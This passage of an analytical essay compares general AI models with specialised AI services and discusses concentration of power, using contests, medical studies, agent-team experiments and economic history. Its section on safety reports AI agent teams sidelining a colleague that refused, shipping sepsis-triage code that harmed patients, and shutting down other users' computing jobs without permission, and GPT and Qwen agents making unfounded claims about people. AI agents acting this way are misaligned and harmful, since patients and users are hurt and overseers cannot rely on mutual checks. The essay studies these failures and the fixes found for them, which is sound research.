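Drexler wants people to divide an ambitious goal, such as curing cancer, into narrower ones that they can check. Peter McCluskey estimates in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) that this would delay a cure "maybe by hours, maybe by months". He expects most people to accept such a delay for safety. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent instead, but the cancer example came close enough to unsettle him. He also worries that AI systems could develop faster if they designed their own ways of communicating, which people might not be able to follow.

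In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks there is already a strong incentive to replace tools with agents. Tools give people information to act on, while agents act for themselves. In share trading, as in AI research, people become the slowest step once the programs are fast enough, so the better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Removing the person can also improve the quality of the results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers, and at first grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, Branwen reports, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people contributed mainly by preparing the computer's openings.

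Branwen also argues that agents will be better at thinking than tools. A system that can act can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as any tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

This is a good argument for expecting agents, but a much weaker one for expecting a single general agent. A program that trades shares without asking anyone is an agent, but it does only one job. A market of specialised agents, each acting at full speed within its own field, would fit everything Branwen describes. The argument is a bigger problem for Drexler's safeguards, which rely on people being involved in the important decisions, than for Hanson's forecast of many suppliers. Ngo goes further, arguing that if a chief executive can't improve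 on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and its separate systems may merge into one that pursues a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

Hanson answers all these critics by arguing that broad systems need a lot of internal structure. He accuses them of treating AI as "a glorious new shiny unified thing" to which the history of business and software doesn't apply. He observes that beginning programmers also overestimate how easily they can build a large system without structure, and that particular technologies have become more or less integrated over the years, with no general trend.

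This answers a claim that the critics don't need to make. Ngo already expects modules, and Shah's integrated network could learn a complicated structure in training. Neither kind of structure gives an outside supplier anything to sell, because a supplier needs a boundary where it can hand over finished work and a buyer can judge its quality. Hanson has good reason to expect structure in large AI systems, but he gives less reason to expect such boundaries.

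### A job of twenty steps

A simple calculation shows how much depends on those boundaries. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A general system succeeds at each step 98.5% of the time, so it finishes

0.985²⁰ ≈ 74% of jobs.

Specialists succeed at each step 99.5% of the time, which would be enough to finish 90% of jobs if they never had to pass work to one another. But twenty specialists need 19 hand-offs, and at each one they may lose information or misunderstand what the next specialist needs. If a hand-off succeeds 98% of the time, they finish

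0.995²⁰ × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 62%,

and the generalist wins. If a hand-off succeeds 99.5% of the time, they finish 82% and the specialists win. The two sides are equal at a hand-off rate of about 98.9%.

For *n* steps, with success rates of *g* for the generalist and *s* for the specialists, the break-even rate is

*q* = (*g*/*s*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

In a long job the exponent is close to 1, so specialists keep their lead only if hand-offs fail less often than about one percent of the time, which is the specialists' advantage per step here. If general systems improve faster than specialists, that advantage shrinks and the hand-offs have to become almost perfect.

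Much also depends on where people divide the job. Suppose four specialists each take five closely related steps, at the same 99.5% per step. They need only three hand-offs, and even if each hand-off succeeds 98% of the time, they finish 85% of jobs. The break-even rate for hand-offs falls to 93.5%. But each specialist now has to be equally good at five things. This follows the make-or-buy rule, which keeps steps that need close coordination together and divides the job where little has to cross the boundary.

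A system that fails more often can still be cheaper if its failures are obvious and harmless, because the customer can simply try again. Suppose the generalist charges $1 per attempt and the specialists together charge 50 cents. With the poor hand-offs, a finished job costs about $1.35 from the generalist and 81 cents from the specialists, although the specialists fail more often. When a failure is hard to notice or does serious harm, as with a wrong dose in a discharge letter, a higher success rate matters much more than the price.

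Checking the specialists' work can reverse the result again. If a check catches and repairs half of all failures, including failed hand-offs, the specialists with poor hand-offs finish 79% of jobs, more than the unchecked generalist. But the generalist finishes 86% if the same check works equally well on its steps. Checking therefore favours separate services only if they are easier to check, or if different systems notice errors that one system would miss in its own work.

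The model assumes that failures are independent and that every step is equally hard, and all its rates are invented. It does show that specialists can be better at every step and still lose the job to one integrated system.

### Local knowledge and central control

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) suggests that AI will make central control more efficient, even where it used to fail. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and where to find spare stock, but could never write all of it down for a distant office. The paper argues that AI weakens this objection by turning more local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own, and by letting the headquarters process far more of that data.

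Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Contracts can't cover everything, so ownership matters: a manager who owns the oven can still use it if negotiations with the headquarters fail, and therefore has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Against this, the headquarters can coordinate the cafés if it owns both. Let *λ* be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let *α* be the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could obtain alone. Central ownership is certainly better if

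*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If managers could obtain a fifth of the value on their own, central ownership is guaranteed to win when joint direction raises the value of their effort by more than 60%. If they could obtain nothing on their own, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership may also win when these conditions aren't met.

When only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the model supports Hayek's view. The headquarters could buy the oven but couldn't use it well without the manager, who would then have less reason to learn. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the headquarters can own both the oven and the knowledge, and the rule above applies.

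Limited attention is the other obstacle. With *N* similar cafés, of which the headquarters can follow only *K*, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and *α* = 0.2, central control is worthwhile only if *λ* is above 6 when headquarters can follow just 20 cafés, but the threshold falls to just over 1.2 when it can follow all 100. An AI that can read every café's records could therefore make central control worthwhile without any change in the cafés.

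Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to give out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers began deciding what each shop would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

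Walmart's history also partly fits Hanson's view. Its headquarters took decisions away from shop managers, but the company kept buying goods from manufacturers and gave them live sales data to help them plan. Better information centralised control within the company and made it easier to deal with outside suppliers. Most of this happened before modern AI, so it shows only the effects of easier access to information.

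The model allows managers to deal with headquarters but not directly with each other, so it doesn't compare central ownership with the arrangement Hanson has in mind, a market in which local suppliers coordinate by trading. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that the logic can reverse. If headquarters' own knowledge becomes easy to transfer outwards, small owners may be able to do what only headquarters could do before. They expect headquarters to gain more where decisions depend heavily on one another. Their other reasons to decentralise include rare situations with little data, decisions that can't wait for a distant computer, laws that require human judgement, and incomplete contracts. Contracts stay incomplete even between machines because the machines create new situations to plan for.

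### Copies instead of employees

Firms stop growing partly because they consist of people. Employees have their own careers and interests, they hide mistakes from their managers, and nobody can keep track of everything a large organisation does. Copies of one AI model may not have these problems, so the history of firms may be a poor guide to the limits of AI.

Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI copies all serving the same person could ask one another for honest information. A company made of them would avoid the cost of making employees act in its interest, and could control much larger parts of the economy than companies do now. Monopolies in different industries could merge and charge each other efficient prices. Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, adding that an AI with perfectly loyal parts has no disgruntled employees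 for a rival to poach.

Copying brings other advantages of scale. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a firm that needs to find or create a brilliant engineer only once, since further copies require just the computing power to run them. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that a developer with twice the computing power can both run twice as many copies and train a better model for them all. If doubling the training computation makes each copy 20% more productive, total output rises by a factor of 2.4. The calculation assumes that prices stay the same, but selling so much more output would probably lower them. It also concerns one developer's scale, which can grow very large while thousands of other firms use the model to sell particular services.

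Shah found Dai's argument compelling but thought it left some problems unsolved. From his experience of large companies, he thought the main difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for anyone to understand, even employees who wanted to help. Loyal copies would still have to tell each other what they know. In 2025 leading models could take in at most a couple of thousand pages at once, and a large company produces far more. Dai answered that a company could divide itself into units that operate almost like separate firms, with a chief executive who looks for the rare cases where coordination is worthwhile. Hanson had described such an arrangement. Shah worried that the units would no longer face competition, so nobody would discover which ones were inefficient. By the end of the exchange, though, he was more convinced that conflicting interests are the larger problem.

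Hanson's view was that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Dai could not find where Hanson explained which other factors he meant, and got no answer when he asked. This omission matters because conflicting interests are a large part of the standard explanation of why firms stop growing. If AI removes those conflicts, Hanson needs the other factors to be large enough to limit growth on their own.

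Copies with identical parameters can still have different goals. One copy of a model might negotiate for a hospital and another for a drug company, and each would try to get the better price. Dai's argument applies to copies that serve one owner. Copies can also diverge as they learn. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that an AI which masters a new field could pass the skill to others by copying the relevant parameters. A commenter doubted that this would still work once AI systems keep learning while in use. If a thousand copies spend a year in different jobs, their parameters will differ, and combining what they have learned may be as hard as getting a thousand experts to agree.

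Cheaper coordination can also help the market as much as the firm. Suppose a firm saves *t* on each task it brings inside, because it no longer has to deal with a supplier, and that organising *n* tasks costs *kn*² in total. Each extra task then adds about 2*kn* to the cost of organisation, so the firm should stop growing at

*n* = *t*/(2*k*).

With *t* = 10 and *k* = 0.05, it does 100 tasks itself. If AI makes organisation ten times cheaper, the best size rises to 1,000 tasks, as Dai expects. But if AI also makes it ten times cheaper to find suppliers, contract with them and check their work, *t* falls to 1 and the best size is 100 again. Dai discusses the first change in detail but says little about the second.

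Which cost falls further probably depends on the work. A buyer can test software without trusting the company that wrote it, so AI could make such work much easier to buy. But a business strategy may look just as good when it doesn't serve the buyer's interests, and its faults may take years to appear. For that kind of work, a system that already knows the buyer's affairs and shares the buyer's aims has an advantage that a contract can't easily match.

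## General models against specialised systems in practice

Researchers can measure the drawbacks of dividing work for AI more directly by giving general and specialised systems the same job. Theories about these drawbacks don't establish how large each one is. Programming contests suit this comparison because each program either passes a set of hidden tests or fails.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares general reasoning models with one that engineers prepared specifically for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave its general model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. Engineers then added a strategy for choosing which programs to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem, grouped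 those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

The next general model, o3, had no such strategy. OpenAI had it write about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The table also gives ratings on Codeforces, a website that runs contests and rates entrants.

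| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | not given |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1,807 | 156 (random choice of programs) |
| o1-ioi, with the strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. o1-ioi could write programs good enough for gold but struggled to pick them out. When it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 with no strategy for choosing among them. o3 had learned in training to check its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' answers. Engineers had built a separate stage for this kind of checking, and reinforcement learning produced something similar inside one model. That fits Shah's expectation that integrated systems will take over work that people once divided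 into stages.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because it sets an older specialist against a newer generalist, and OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells general models. Hand-built strategies can still improve a given model a good deal. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs to bring a general open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to gold-medal level on the 2025 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) still used a specialised pipeline, from the choice of training problems to repeated correction of the answers.

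Specialising a model therefore works, but the advantage may not last. o1-ioi's preparation added 541 rating points, and less than four months after the contest OpenAI announced a general model that made up the whole difference. If specialisation doubled a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, general models would catch up in about 3.6 months at the current pace, unless the specialist moved to a newer base model.

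### Medicine

The newest medical evidence is contradictory. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a dispute over a study that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in June 2026. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 questions from two public tests, where a panel of AI models marked the answers. They also did better on 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, where three physicians ranked each set of answers without knowing which system had written them.

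The public tests are weak evidence, because the general models' training data may have included the questions and answers. The results on real queries are more convincing, although Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT suspects that the general models benefited from their fluent, conversational style. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, claiming that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped design and run that study's data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers.

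Adam Rodman, a physician who had no part in Oermann's study, uses both kinds of system. He looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion. If many doctors find that this works best, the two kinds of system can coexist.

The lead has changed hands several times since 2023, partly because studies compared different things:

- *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with only 345 million parameters, trained on hospital notes, beat far larger general models that had only instructions and examples to go on.
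- Nine months later, Microsoft's *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) found that GPT-4, with better prompting, beat Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions while making about a tenth as many calls to the model.
- *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that medical versions of open models reasoned better than general models of the same size. On one test of understanding medical text, GPT-4 scored 71.3 and the best specialised system 90.0.
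- In *BRIDGE* (2025), most medical models did worse than general ones on text from real clinical practice.

*BRIDGE* attributes this last result partly to the medical models having been built on outdated general ones. It also notes that the medical models were trained mainly on journals, while the test used clinical records. A specialist can lose for either reason even if specialisation is valuable. Some smaller studies still find specialists ahead. In *GastroGPT*, experts gave a model customised for gastroenterology 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, against 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. In *Battle of the Bots*, a comparison of 15 tools on bone and joint infections, OpenEvidence shared the top places with Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant.

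### Where specialists keep their place

General models are less likely to displace specialised systems in fields where the answer is not text. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, using a network designed for this one job. A general language model gets better results by running AlphaFold than by predicting the position of each atom itself. The general model can plan the research while AlphaFold does one bounded step, much as in Drexler's account of services.

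Small models can also stay in use because they are cheaper. *BRIDGE* found that larger models consistently outperformed smaller ones but cost more to run. A router can get some of the benefits of both by sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. ChatGPT worked this way when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, with OpenAI supplying both the router and the models.

Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per request and a large one costs 20 cents. If the router sends 80% of requests to the small model, the average cost falls to 4.8 cents. But if, on 3% of all requests, the small model fails where the large one would have succeeded, and each failure costs the customer $5, these failures add an average of 15 cents per request and the saving almost disappears. Routing is therefore attractive for sorting emails and much less so for checking prescriptions. Claims about how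 much routing saves need some caution, because sellers of routers and small models profit when customers believe that most requests are easy, while sellers of large models profit when customers believe the opposite.

### Whether abilities rise together

If the model that is best at programming were also best at medicine, law and everything else, specialised systems could compete on little except price. Epoch AI examined this by comparing how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

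A correlation of 0.73 between benchmark scores is strong, but different models can still lead on different benchmarks. If scores follow bell curves, the better of two models on one benchmark is worse on another nearly a quarter of the time. This is why several developers could each lead on some of Artificial Analysis's nine tests in October 2026.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that best account for the differences between models. The most important combination gives every benchmark a positive weight and explains about half of the variation. The next is much weaker and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

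The essay offers two explanations for the general factor, and both would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose two skills are completely unrelated, but developers improve both every year. Across models of different ages, this general progress spreads the scores on each skill with a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual models then differ from the trend by a further 6 points at random. The correlation between the skills is

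10² / (10² + 6²) ≈ 0.74,

almost exactly what Epoch AI found, although among models released on the same day it would be zero. Epoch AI itself warns that correlations are higher when the models are years apart, because newer models are better at almost any task.

Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is also evidence for it, though such training might improve other skills too.

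*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also finds strong positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. It notes that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities somebody has. A general factor therefore doesn't show that one system can do everything, and a system could do everything without a general factor.

Yudkowsky's view fits the deep world better, while the contingent world resembles Hanson's picture of intelligence as a large collection of separate tools. But even in the contingent world, one company can pay for all the tools and put them in the same network. Task lumpiness would then come from shared training costs and customers' preference for one product, as with smartphones.

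### One agent or a team

A general model can work alone or as one member of a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. In the first kind of team, members worked separately and a further step combined their answers. The second had a coordinator, the third let all members talk to each other, and the fourth had both a coordinator and direct conversation between members. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget.

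| Kind of work | Change in performance when a team replaced one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, the success rate rose from 35% for one agent to 63% for a team with a coordinator. The team's agents could study regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time, while a single agent ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. In Minecraft planning, teams did worse than a single agent. To build a certain wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team's messages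 used up computation needed for the task.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because they had less to gain and still had to coordinate. Kim and colleagues estimated that mistakes, through failures of coordination, multiplied the work by 17.2 when agents worked separately and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked their results.

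Their model predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The two software benchmarks used just 20 tasks each, and all the models tested are at least a year old. Even so, the gains and losses closely follow the make-or-buy rule, with teams doing best where the parts of a job depended little on each other.

Most teams of this kind contain no specialists, only copies of one model with different instructions. A single copy can imitate such a team by playing each part in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this produces the same conversations with the same probabilities as the team. The single agent is often cheaper to run as well, because it does not have to reprocess shared text for every member. Larger teams also become less efficient. In *When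 the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which had agents build web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that.

These results seem to leave little reason to use a large team, except perhaps when a developer has a hard problem and a great deal of hardware. Kim and colleagues kept the total budget fixed, so each extra agent left less computation for the others. A developer with more hardware could add computation with each agent and run the agents at the same time, whereas a single agent playing every part has to work through the parts one after another.

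### Ten thousand copies of one model

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

All the agents ran on one internal model, which OpenAI upgraded to a more fully trained version during the work. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the breakdown was impossible, and others tried to prove that it could happen. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this result, and encouraged different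 groups to try different approaches. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, spent another 17 hours converting the proof into a form a computer could check. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output for Navier–Stokes. If all of this came from the successful group, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 20 minutes. If they all worked throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work. Although there is a proof that one agent can imitate a team, a single agent would have needed about a hundred years to do that much work.

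Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computation cost several million dollars. It also notes that the result owes much to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed an unusual method for attacking such problems. The agents built on their ideas as one research group builds on another's.

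Neither side of the 2008 debate clearly described this way of working, although Wei Dai's company of loyal copies came close. It has high task lumpiness in training and low task lumpiness in use. A developer has to pay for an entire frontier model before a single copy can do anything, and the same training serves every role. The developer can then put a hundred copies on one problem and ten thousand on another, reassign them from day to day, and have different copies pursue opposite answers to the same question.

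Hanson can fairly say that a hard job again needed division of labour. Drexler can point out that people set the problems, divided the groups and chose when to pass ideas between them. But one company owned the model behind every worker, and no one outside the company could pay to use it. The case therefore does not support the expectation that specialisation will spread power among many firms, since a single developer with enough chips can produce its own workforce.

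Copies tend to think alike, a weakness that a varied group of specialists might avoid. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If all nine reason the same way from the same facts and choose the larger service, they complete only six jobs and leave the other service idle. In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave the agents in each group either the same number to consider or different ones. In two of the models, agents chose each service about as often either way, but the groups completed markedly more jobs when the numbers differed. OpenAI kept thousands of copies from all following the same idea by giving its groups different versions of the problem and encouraging different approaches.

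### Whether dividing the work makes it safer

Drexler argued that separate services are easier to control than one agent, partly because they can check each other. Experiments with teams of language models give reason to doubt that such checking happens by default.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same 12 tasks, each with a conflict between a business goal and an ethical one. In ten of them, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. In the other two, they wrote software. On average, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics.

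Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference for Claude Opus 4.1. The single agents' lead fell from 2.92 points on a seven-point scale to 2.27 when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. In the teams, a refusal often changed nothing, because the other agents stopped emailing the one that refused and wrote the proposal without it.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason. In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Both together were impossible. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and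 catching 27 of them costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents had to choose between money and lives. Each team had a project manager that split the program into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

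More capable models do not always have a larger gap, though. In a second task, the agents built a system to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, does not show how safely a team of its copies will behave on another task.

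Srinivasan and colleagues found that much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents had an advantage of 24 percentage points over teams, which fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

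Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

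The failure of mutual review is awkward for Drexler but does not refute him. He wanted critics that differed in training and knowledge, but every team in these experiments consisted of copies of one Claude model, so the results do not show that a varied set of critics would fail too. They do count against the common shortcut of giving several copies of a model different job titles and treating them as independent checks.

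The agents in those teams shared a goal, but in a market, different agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. It compared one coordinator serving all the users with a team of agents that each served one user and could communicate with each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The first two rows show the share of the best possible value achieved, and the last shows how often the clinic both saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who had made way.

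| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per user | Team after the most effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, and the coordinator honored one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents often committed to an order before reading the message containing the request. In more than half of the Claude teams' attempts, an agent made an unfounded claim about somebody. A Claude model judged which claims were unfounded, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

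The computing-budget problem was worse in larger teams. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs in which agents did this usually scored higher overall, but that didn't help the users whose jobs were shut down.

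The fixes were mostly simple. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. In the clinic, they told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. With such rules, separate agents could do better than one coordinator, so dividing the work did not make the original gap unavoidable.

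These experiments also leave out prices, which Hanson's markets and Drexler and Miller's auctions depend on. The agents sharing the computing budget could argue with each other and cancel each other's jobs, but they had no prices to show whose work mattered most. Their failure is evidence against dividing work among agents without prices, leadership or clear rules, but it does not show how well a real market of agents would do. Agents can be given a leader only if somebody has the authority to appoint one, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may have that authority when agents belonging to many different people meet in the same system.

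## How past technologies spread, and who supplies AI now

Farming and industry spread across much of the world instead of staying with the groups that began them, and Hanson expects AI to spread too. His expectation covers how fast people adopt a technology, how many firms supply it, and who gains from using it, which can vary separately. American households took decades to get telephones, but that didn't stop a single company, AT&T, from supplying most of them for much of the twentieth century. Slow adoption is also weak evidence against foom, because a developer whose AI is far ahead of every rival may not need customers.

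### Electric motors

Thomas Edison made a practical light bulb in 1879. Two decades later, only 3% of American homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. These figures come from the economic historian Paul David, as reported in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain why factories took so long to benefit from electricity. In an old factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the same shafts, so the layout hardly changed. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work, in a lighter single-storey building,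 and alter one department without stopping the rest. But few owners could profitably scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked, so most of the change waited for new buildings.

Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over that decade, manufacturers' output for a given amount of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1%. This growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups. David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the improvement. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

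While factories were slowly reorganising, the supply of electricity became more concentrated. Many factories had generated their own electricity, but by about 1917 large central power stations had overtaken them, and regional utilities were selling electricity at falling prices under state regulation. A second set of wires along every street would have been wasteful, so a factory could usually buy from only one utility. Despite slow adoption and a dominant supplier in each region, manufacturers of nearly every kind gained from electricity.

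### Hybrid corn

Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the older varieties. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that its share of the corn acreage followed an S-shaped curve almost everywhere in the United States. Such a curve has the form

share = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *K* is the final level, *t*₀ is the date at which the share reaches half of it, and *b* is the speed. When *b* is 1, the share climbs from 12% to 88% of its final level in four years.

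Iowa changed over at almost exactly that speed. According to Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, hybrids covered 0.7% of the state's corn acreage in 1933 and 99.5% in 1943, which implies a *b* of about 1.02. Nationally, the share rose from 0.1% in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960, which implies a *b* of about 0.38. The national figure is lower mainly because regions started at different times. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each climate, and seed companies began where they expected the largest profits.

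Griliches thought farmers also switched fastest where they had most to gain. Sutch disputes this for the early years. He finds that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936, and attributes early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. The department's head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 showed that some hybrids survived dry weather better. A smooth S-shaped curve fits either account, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether people are adopting a technology because it pays or because somebody has persuaded them that it will.

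Adoption was nearly complete long before the seed market became most concentrated. USDA Economic Research Service's *The Seed Industry in U.S. Agriculture* counts 190 companies selling corn seed in the 1930s, of which 105 were still in business in the 1990s. The four largest held about 60% of the market in 1973, 55% in 1983 and 69% in 1997. Fuglie and MacDonald's *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (2023) reports that two companies accounted for 72% of corn acreage by 2018–20, and attributes the change partly to biotechnology and to stronger legal protection for new varieties. A market that has several suppliers while a technology is spreading may therefore have far fewer later.

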